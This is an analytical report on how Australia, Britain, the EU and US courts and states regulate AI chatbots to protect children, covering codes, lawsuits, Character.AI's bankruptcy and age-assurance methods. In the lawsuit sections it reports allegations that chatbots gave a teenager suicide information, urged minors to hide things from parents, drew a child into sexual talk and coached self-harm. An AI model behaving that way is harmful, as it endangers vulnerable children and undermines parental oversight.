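Australia's rules are called the Age-Restricted Material Codes. Industry bodies draft a code for each kind of service, and the regulator, eSafety, registers it if it meets the legal requirements. If a draft falls short, eSafety can write a binding standard instead, according to its *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*. eSafety registered nine codes in 2025, according to *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird. Three took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026.

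The six later codes apply to generative AI services and AI companions, as well as to app stores, games, pornography sites and device makers, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. *Australia turns its AI crackdown on the gatekeepers* (2026) names ChatGPT among the services that must comply. The codes cover a chatbot even if its operator calls it an assistant, and nobody has to decide whether it meets a user's "social needs", as a Californian court might have to.

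The codes restrict pornography, high-impact violence, simulated gambling, and material about self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Much of this is legal for adults, and AAP's *Crackdown on 'lawful but awful' content to protect kids* reports that eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant calls it "lawful but awful". A companion chatbot must either be unable to generate such content or use appropriate age assurance, and it must provide crisis and mental health information.

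If the girl lived in Sydney, the operator could comply without learning her age by making sure that its assistant gives nobody a starvation diet. An operator that wanted to discuss extreme fasting more freely with adults would have to check ages first. Blocking content for everyone is simpler for most assistants, but a company that sells sexual role-play can't block sexual content without giving up its product. No filter stops every harmful reply, so eSafety will have to decide how many failures to tolerate before it concludes that a company isn't preventing the content.

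The definitions come from the National Classification Scheme, which Australia also uses to rate films and games. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the requirements focus on images and videos, although they also deal with AI-generated material and companion chatbots. These ratings suit explicit content better than harmful relationships. A character that declares its love for a 14-year-old and asks her to keep it secret may never produce anything that film ratings would restrict. eSafety's summary of what the codes cover also doesn't mention drug promotion.

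If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. A company that then breaches the direction may face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. This gives a careless company a chance to correct itself, but it may pay nothing for harm that occurs before the direction.

Australia also requires search engines and app stores to help keep children away from adult services. According to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*, search engines had to introduce age checks for logged-in users by 27 June 2026. App stores had until 9 September to check the ages of people who download apps rated R18+ (adults only). The app-store check doesn't cover assistants with a lower rating or companion chatbots that a child opens in a web browser.

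Shortly before the March deadline, eSafety warned that it could also act against app stores and search engines that provide access to noncompliant chatbots. This threat matters most for small foreign services. A company with no staff or assets in Australia may ignore a fine, but it will lose many new users if Apple removes its app.

eSafety appears to have announced no penalty against a chatbot operator in the codes' first nine months. The companion services that it questioned in 2025 changed their products or left the country around the time the codes took effect, so the prospect of enforcement may have had some influence. No court has yet had to decide what the codes require of a chatbot.

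### Why Britain's law misses some chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it fits one of three categories, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots under the* (2026). It can be part of a user-to-user service, where people encounter what other users have shared. It can be a search service, which Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes as one that searches multiple websites or databases for its answers. Or it can publish pornographic content, in which case the operator must use age checks to keep children out.

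Parliament designed the Act for material that people post and find online, but when a chatbot writes a reply for one user from its own model, nobody is posting or finding anything.

Suppose three chatbots give the girl the same diet. The first searched the live web for its answer, so it counts as a search service. The second is a character that a stranger published for others to use, so it is probably part of a user-to-user service. The third, which she may trust most, is a private companion that draws only on its model, so it falls outside the Act.

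The Act treats content that promotes eating disorders or gives instructions for them as among the most harmful to children. A user-to-user service must have proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering it, and a search service must have systems designed to minimise the risk that they do, but neither duty applies to the private companion's operator.

In July 2026 the government said that the majority of the chatbots children use most were already within the Act's scope, but it is unclear how much of each service the Act covers. Ofcom says the duties on illegal and harmful content apply to AI-generated material only when users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. A company could therefore argue that an answer its assistant wrote without searching the web is exempt, even though the assistant can search.

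### The Grok investigation

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X and as a separate service. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. The investigation covered intimate image abuse, pornography that children could access and child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Three days later, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation.

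Ofcom also considered investigating xAI but decided against it in early February, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. CMS explains that xAI's own version of Grok had no user-to-user or search element. Ofcom could therefore investigate only the version attached to a social network, even though a person could make the same kind of image with either.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is investigating both X and xAI. It can do so because its powers depend on how a company uses personal data, not on whether users can share the results. Ofcom can also act against some AI companion services under the category for pornography. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* reports that in January Ofcom began investigating Novi Ltd, which runs the AI companion service Joi.com, over age checks.

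The Grok case is about images, but the same boundary determines whether Ofcom can act when a chatbot encourages a child to starve.

### The new power and the consultation

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers make regulations to bring chatbots that the Online Safety Act does not yet cover under that Act. The ministers responsible for the bill, Hanson and Levitt (2026), write in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the aim is to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and to stop people from using AI services to commit or facilitate the serious crimes that the Online Safety Act calls priority offences. Ministers can also give Ofcom the power to write codes, demand information and take enforcement action.

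Ministers can make regulations faster than Parliament can pass a new act, which is useful when chatbots change every few months. Parliament also scrutinises regulations less, because it can normally approve or reject them but not amend them. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who saw the use of such wide-ranging powers as the problem. The objection is reasonable, because the amendment allowed ministers to change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content.

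On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking only how to close the gap, and that it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Some services may be exempt, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

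According to DCMS, operators in the new category would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and then reduce that risk. The maximum fine would be the same as Ofcom's usual maximum, £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with revenue above £180 million, so a small companion service could be fined more than its annual revenue.

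### Do the proposals cover eating-disorder content?

The December proposals cover only illegal content. The operator of the girl's private companion would have to deal with encouragement of suicide or serious self-harm, which is a crime in Britain, but not with most content that promotes eating disorders. A reply urging her to starve herself might count as encouraging serious self-harm in an extreme case, but Ofcom would have to argue that case by case. The existing duties on search services explicitly cover eating disorders.

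Ministers can't easily remove this difference with the new power, because its two purposes are limited to illegal content and priority offences. Two chatbots could therefore have the same duties on suicide but different duties on anorexia if only one of them searches the web. That is hard to justify, especially since ChatGPT did worst on eating disorders in CCDH's 2025 test. On 9 December a cross-party group of MPs and peers called for stronger regulation of AI services that children use, according to PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026).

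Another 2026 law may fill part of the gap. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers require online services to restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features, whether or not the content is illegal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) set out the government's first plans in June. Chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships will have to exclude everyone under 18. General-purpose chatbots can stay open to minors, but users will have to prove they are adults before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

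CMS (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, the minister responsible, said Britain would be the first country to bar minors from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. In practice, the British rule will add little to Australia's, which already requires such services to check ages or block sexual content. Ministers have yet to write the definitions, so it's uncertain how Britain will treat a companion chatbot that flirts with a child but never becomes explicit.

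In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a second document with the same title, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which adds compulsory breaks for users under 18. Experts will advise on their length and frequency. Ministers also promised to act on chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice. This plan is the most likely to cover the starvation diet, but it contains no specific duty so far. Ministers may also ban children from some services if other measures fail. The measures will exempt chatbots for business or customer service.

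The evidence behind these plans is uneven. The June document cites ParentsTogether Action's persona test of Character.AI, which is good evidence for acting on sexual role-play. It also cites CCDH's *Fake Friend* as evidence of grooming-like behaviour, but *Fake Friend* tested ChatGPT on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, not sexual role-play. To support breaks, the government relies partly on its own consultation, in which 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. People chose whether to respond, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion, and it can't show whether a break would protect a teenager in distress.

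### Three European laws, each with a gap

The European Union has no law specifically about chatbots and children. Of its laws, the AI Act addresses manipulation most directly. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

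A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely child not to log off could fall under this ban. The girl's diet is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the assistant exploited her age rather than just answered a dangerous question badly. The AI Act also requires operators to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It does not list content that chatbots must keep from minors.

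The Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty but covers fewer chatbots. Online platforms that minors can use must take proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those to minors. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

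Under this law, a platform stores material for its users and makes it available to the public. Instagram does this, so the Meta AI chatbot inside it is part of a regulated service. A private companion chatbot does not meet this definition, which leaves Europe with a gap much like Britain's. The Commission can still act when a chatbot is part of a large platform, as it did in January 2026 when it announced an investigation of X and Grok (mentioned in PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'*).

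Data protection law doesn't have this gap, because almost every chatbot processes personal data. It has also led to Europe's clearest enforcement case against a companion chatbot.

### Italy's action against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order took effect immediately and amounted to a temporary ban, since a chatbot can't work without processing what people type. The Garante objected that Replika had no way of checking ages. The app didn't block users who said they were minors, and could give them replies unsuitable for their age.

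Luka later made changes, but in April 2025 the Garante fined it €5 million. The Garante found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using data and had given users inadequate information about it. It also found that Luka had no age checks at the time of the 2023 order, although the company said it excluded minors. The checks Luka added later still had faults, according to the Garante. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model.

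The first order came more than two years before any American state's companion law took effect, and the Garante didn't have to prove that a particular reply had injured a child. But its powers were poorly suited to dealing with harmful content. Luka could have satisfied the privacy rules by finding a valid legal basis, explaining its data use and keeping minors out, without making its replies any safer. An assistant that lawfully admits 15-year-olds could comply with these rules and still write a starvation diet.

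### Prevent, assess or exclude?

In *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, Olunrewaju observes that Australia, Britain, California and New York generally regulate specific categories of generated content. They differ in what they require companies to do about it.

| Rules | The company's main duty | The starvation diet |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's codes | Prevent the content or check ages | Covered |
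| Britain's Online Safety Act, chatbots now in scope | Assess the risk and use systems to prevent or minimise children's exposure | Covered, at least in search results and shared content |
| Britain's proposal for other chatbots | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Mostly not covered |
| Britain's planned rules on sexual chatbots | Keep minors out | Not covered |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Protect minors; the largest services must also assess risks | Covered only on a platform or search engine |
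| EU, AI Act | Do not exploit a child's vulnerability | Covered only in extreme cases |
| EU, data protection law | Handle data lawfully, which for Replika included age checks | Not directly covered |

A duty to prevent harmful content is the easiest for parents to understand and for testers to check. Researchers can open an account as a 15-year-old, ask for a starvation diet and see whether the chatbot provides one. But every company will sometimes break an absolute rule, and a strict regulator would push companies to refuse any question about weight, including one from a girl who wants to know whether her diet is dangerous. Australia could avoid this by publishing the failure rate it considers acceptable and separately testing whether chatbots still answer harmless questions.

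Risk assessment deals better with dangers that nobody has listed, such as a character that isolates a child from her friends. It also lets a small homework app do less than a companion service with millions of users. But a company can write a good assessment and change little, so the success of Britain's approach will depend on whether Ofcom tests the chatbots itself. Britain's proposal for services not yet covered also loses some of the benefit of risk assessment, because a company that has to assess only illegal content has no legal reason to look for content that is harmful but legal.

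Excluding minors makes most sense for a service built for sexual role-play, since a 14-year-old loses little and no filter could make the product suitable for her. It makes much less sense for assistants, which children use for schoolwork and sometimes for questions they can't ask at home. Exclusion also protects only the children the company identifies. Replika's owner said it did not admit minors, but in early 2023 a child could tell the app her age and keep talking.

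## What have lawsuits by families and states achieved?

Lawsuits over chatbots and minors have led to confidential settlements with several families and one influential early ruling, but no verdict. No court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot injured a minor, so claims by families and states about what a chatbot told a particular child remain allegations unless the company has admitted them.

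### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son Sewell was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. That October, she sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that Sewell had grown attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*, that it had drawn him into sexual conversations, that other characters had posed as therapists, and that nobody had stepped in when he wrote about suicide. She included Google because, she alleged, it had helped to develop the technology.

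The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. When Conway let most of the case continue on 21 May 2025, she therefore made no finding about what the chatbot had done or why Sewell died.

Character.AI's main defence was free speech. It compared its chatbot to films, songs and video games, whose makers have usually defeated similar suits. Judge Conway wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) count as speech, but she didn't rule out that they could. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the defence again later with more evidence.

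Judge Conway let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design but not over the ideas it expressed. The two are hard to separate in practice. Garcia could sue over the missing age check, a design choice that let a 14-year-old receive sexual messages, without asking the court to judge the messages themselves, which are expression. Conway also kept Google in the case, partly because it had allegedly supplied a component of the product. That matters to anyone suing a small operator, because the company behind the underlying technology may have far more money.

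In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. Settling spared the families years of litigation and a public trial about their children's private messages. But it meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to a death, and no appeals court would review Conway's ruling, which other judges may follow but don't have to.

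### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. According to their lawsuit, it discouraged him from letting his family see how ill he was, gave him information about suicide, and offered to help with a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody ended the conversations. If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

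The parents later also accused OpenAI of deliberately loosening its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died, which would be intentional misconduct rather than carelessness.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to get around its safeguards.

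OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is the weakest. The company invited teenagers to use ChatGPT, and its safeguards are meant to protect users like a suicidal teenager. Under product liability law, companies are also generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee.

The 100 referrals are better evidence, but they don't rebut the parents' main complaint. In CCDH's test, ChatGPT often warned the user and then gave dangerous advice anyway, so OpenAI and the Raines could both be describing the conversations accurately. A jury would have to read the full transcripts. OpenAI filed them with the court under seal and said the parents had quoted them selectively.

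Adam's earlier illness is OpenAI's strongest point. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they recognise exceptions. ChatGPT need not have been the only cause, but the parents have to persuade a jury that it was a substantial one. A history of suicidal thoughts makes that harder, though it could also help them, since a company that sees a user describe such a history has more reason to be careful.

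OpenAI came closest to an admission in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That statement supports the parents' account of how ChatGPT could have failed, but OpenAI has not admitted that its safeguards failed this way in Adam's case.

The case appears to have had no verdict by early December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, most of them about adults. Bernard and Hendrix count five new private suits in one week of October 2026.

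### States join in

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government. It sued Character.AI's owner and founders under the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws. Kentucky alleges that the service exposed children to sexual content, violence, substance abuse and self-harm, and lacked effective age checks, parental controls and filters, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*.

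The states then turned to OpenAI. Eleven sued it between June and November 2026:

| State and date | Main legal claims | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Damages; up to $10,000 per wilful violation; parents' consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13 |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, 14 October | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages, deletion of data |
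| Texas, 23 October | Consumer protection and a state law on children's online safety | No access for minors; $10,000 per violation; independent safety reviews |
| Oregon, 17 November | Endangering children and misleading parents about safety | $2.035 billion |

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably endangers the health or safety of a whole community. States have sued tobacco and opioid companies for public nuisance, partly because a court can then order the company to repair the damage as well as stop causing it.

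### Florida's case in detail

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts and names Altman personally. Florida alleges that he chose which features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Its simplest claim about minors is that OpenAI advertised falsely when it told the public that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", because using the chatbot can lead to self-harm, addiction and declining mental abilities.

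Florida also objects to how the parental controls work. OpenAI doesn't require teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's, and parents without a linked account get no warnings. Parents with a linked account get alerts only in limited situations and can't ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, but cites no source for that number.

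The evidence is thinner than the number of counts suggests. In the part about minors, Florida relies on published studies, news reports and the Raines' complaint, and the only child it names is Adam, who lived in California. Some of the research concerns other products. For example, Florida cites a study of teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots to show that teenagers become addicted to ChatGPT. It also claims that "every investigation" of teenagers' use of ChatGPT leads to the same result, but surveys and tests have produced mixed findings.

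These gaps matter more for fraud than for the deception count, which doesn't require proof of injury. To win damages for fraud, Florida must show that people relied on the slogan and were harmed as a result. It will probably need testimony from Florida families or OpenAI's own records to show this.

In June, Florida didn't ask for any particular filter or crisis protocol. But Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that in September the state requested a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards. A temporary injunction applies while a case continues. To get one, a state usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Florida's attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida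 asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### Ten more states, but fewer separate cases

The eight states that sued on 14 October each filed in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, that this earns users' trust, and that ChatGPT then coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from minors.

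The states also complain about dangerous medical advice to adults and AI agents that hacked into other companies, and they want to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves. Combining these subjects with child safety in one suit may help the states portray OpenAI as reckless. It could also slow a settlement, since OpenAI might readily accept stronger protections for teenagers but resist limits on its research.

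Texas is suing OpenAI under two state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI violated the consumer protection law by misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable, offering unsuitable content without adequate age verification, and letting the chatbot pretend to have human emotions. It also alleges that the company violated the SCOPE Act, which covers children's online safety, by failing to protect minors. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to bar Texan minors from ChatGPT. Such a ban would go further than California's Adam's Law, which lets minors use chatbots with limits. OpenAI could object that a ban would block lawful information as well as harmful replies.

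Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, was funding the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, Texas's attorney general. This is a reason to read Paxton's statements sceptically, but it doesn't affect whether his evidence is sound. Attorneys general of both parties have taken action over chatbots and children.

Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so the eleven state suits do not amount to eleven independent investigations. Texas also uses Florida's phrase "a web of deceit" to explain OpenAI's growth. Copying is normal in coordinated litigation and saves public money, but if one judge finds a shared argument unconvincing, others may well agree.

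Oregon's demand for $2.035 billion is the largest specific sum. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, sets out the state's allegations that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and makes them emotionally dependent. Oregon's consumer protection law allows up to $25,000 for a wilful violation, so the demand equals the maximum penalty for 81,400 violations. The final penalty could depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation, which might be each child who used ChatGPT, each harmful reply or each misleading advertisement.

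### How OpenAI answers the states

OpenAI told the states that it has built protections for minors into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) carries the company's fullest reply, in which it said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. The company also called for rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

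These figures suggest that most teenagers use ChatGPT in ordinary ways, but they show little about those at risk. The same teenager can use it for homework in the afternoon and talk to it about suicide at night. An average also hides heavy users. If 1% of teenagers spent four hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 2.4 minutes to the daily average.

OpenAI's best defense may be that ChatGPT has changed. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the new version may be no safer. A later improvement wouldn't excuse earlier deception, so OpenAI could still owe penalties. But a judge asked to order changes will want to know how ChatGPT behaves now, so the states need tests of the current version, such as those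 the Youth AI Safety Institute and CCDH published in October.

### British Columbia's suit over a school shooting

British Columbia's case differs from the others because it concerns a ChatGPT user's attack on other people. In February 2026, a shooter killed several people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, including children at a school. On 21 September, the province sued OpenAI in a federal court in California for failing to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to the Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026).

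British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the school shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If this is true, OpenAI can hardly argue, as it did over the Florida university shooting, that it could not have known of the danger.

If the province wins, companies that fear liability may report far more users to the police, including teenagers who only wrote a violent story or were briefly angry. A duty limited to credible and imminent threats would reduce that risk.

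### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, under a procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The assets it could sell included its users' conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that, according to the states, these came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data also included IP addresses, which can reveal a rough location, and risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged.

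A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for Character.AI's platform and user data. Disney separately offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of the data. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour users' requests to delete their conversations, and could use the data however it liked. Character.AI said that its privacy policy still protected users' information and that users could delete their accounts.

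At the states' request, the court had already ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who examines how a sale would affect users. In early December the company said it would leave minors' accounts out of the sale. The states can reasonably claim some credit for this. However, the exclusion can cover only accounts that the company knows belong to minors, so a 15-year-old who registered as an adult may still have had private conversations sold.

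The states also fear that a buyer could undo Character.AI's limits on minors. The company's ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, and a buyer of its software, characters and brand wouldn't automatically be bound by that public promise. In their first filing, in October, the states repeated allegations that the company's chatbots had exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, encouraged them to use illegal drugs and told them to hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

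A buyer would also have a reason to break the promise. Minors hold about a tenth of the American accounts, and open-ended chat attracted them. Public criticism may worry a little-known investment company less than it worried Character.AI. Adam's Law wouldn't prevent a reversal, because it doesn't exclude minors. The states could ask the court to make the ban a condition of the sale, so that the buyer would risk penalties for reversing it.

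Bankruptcy also weakens the position of anyone who still has a claim against Character.AI. A filing automatically stops most private suits against a company, and the people suing must usually share what remains with its other creditors. A state can generally continue a case to enforce its laws, but it can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy. The two bids totaled $30 million, which a few large claims could exhaust.

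### Settlements, documents and product changes

The states hope to repeat their success against Meta. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement came almost three years after the states' first big joint suit, in October 2023, and followed the release of many internal documents. The suits against OpenAI are only months old. Oregon has little more than 1% of the American population but is asking for about a ninth of what Meta agreed to pay, so its figure looks more like an opening demand than a forecast.

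Lawsuits have not yet revealed much about how chatbot companies made their decisions. The transcripts in the family cases came largely from the children's devices and accounts. The most useful internal documents so far come from New Mexico's suit against Meta over social media. According to the state, emails that became public in January 2026 show that Meta let minors use companion chatbots even though its safety staff had warned that the chatbots could have sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of choosing the documents selectively.

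The public may learn more from the OpenAI cases, because plaintiffs can demand relevant records once a case passes its early stages. Those records could show how many teenagers OpenAI's classifiers flagged and what the company did next. This power matters because a company may otherwise refuse to share records. British Columbia's attorney general, for example, says OpenAI refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). But an early settlement could keep such records secret, as may have happened in *Garcia*.

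OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines filed their case, and Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October. The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some effect, but regulators, journalists and legislators were pressing the companies during the same weeks, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

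### What courts have not decided

It is still unclear whether a jury will accept that a chatbot's replies were a substantial cause of a child's death. If juries won't, product liability will do little for families whose children were already ill, and those children are the most likely to confide in a chatbot. States could still pursue their deception claims.

No appeals court appears to have ruled on Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses. Courts also seem not to have decided whether a company can hold a 16-year-old to terms of use he probably never read. American law usually lets minors withdraw from contracts, so OpenAI's defense based on those terms could fail even if Adam broke them.

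Judges also haven't ordered any company to add a particular safeguard for minors. Florida's request for an injunction could be the first test of whether they will. Keeping all minors off ChatGPT would be simple to order. An order to stop ChatGPT from giving minors dangerous advice would be narrower, but the judge would have to decide how many failures to allow and who should count them.

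## How do companies tell which users are minors?

A court order to keep minors off ChatGPT would work only as well as OpenAI's method of identifying them, and the same is true of teen versions, time limits and parental alerts. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from asking for a date of birth to checking a passport. Methods that are harder to fool usually require users to reveal more about themselves.

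### Six methods and what they reveal

| Method | What the chatbot company learns | Who else learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth, possibly false | Nobody |
| Age signal | An age bracket | The maker of the phone's operating system holds the age |
| Inference from behaviour | A guess based on the user's activity | Usually nobody |
| Facial age estimation | An estimated age, or a yes or no | The service that runs the check sees a face |
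| Identity document | A date of birth, or confirmation that the user is an adult | The service that runs the check sees a name, photo and date of birth |
| Cryptographic proof | Only that the user is in an age bracket | Whoever issued the credential already knows the date of birth |

Children can get past self-declaration by lying about their age, and eSafety did not accept it as adequate for companion services. It still has some use, because a child who answers honestly can get the right protections from the first message.

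Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the phone's operating system, rather than each app, asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong explain that an app must request an age signal from the operating system when a user downloads and launches it. The signal places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The app doesn't need the date of birth, but the bracket is only as reliable as the age entered during set-up. If a father gives his daughter his old phone without changing the account, apps will receive an adult's signal. If the account does show a child's age, every app that receives the signal can identify the user as a child, including apps her parents wouldn't trust with that information.

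Age inference uses a classifier that looks for patterns typical of minors. Homework questions in the evening and no activity during school hours would suggest a pupil, though a teacher's account might look similar. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse adults' behaviour as well as children's. The classifier also has little data on new accounts.

In facial age estimation, a program trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates a person's age from a selfie. The program doesn't need to identify the person. It can also work without storing the photo, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updates as companies submit new software.

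For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. The checking service reads the date of birth and often compares the portrait on the document with a live selfie, to stop children from using a parent's ID.

A cryptographic proof can confirm that a user is old enough without revealing their name or date of birth. A trusted body, such as a government agency, first checks the user's date of birth and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a chatbot requests proof of age, the phone calculates a proof that it holds a valid credential with a date of birth before the cut-off. The chatbot company can verify this proof without seeing the credential. The proof doesn't confirm that the person using the phone is the one whose age was checked, unless the phone also checks that.

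### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 go straight into the teen version. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal counts. Full details would help teenagers evade the system, but without them outsiders can't check whether it often mistakes adults, such as students, for minors.

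OpenAI applies its teen protections when its age-prediction model has low confidence or lacks information about a user. The number of adults this affects depends on the confidence threshold, which the company doesn't publish. Predictions can also change, so OpenAI may move an adult to the teen version after months of ordinary use. The account stays open, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

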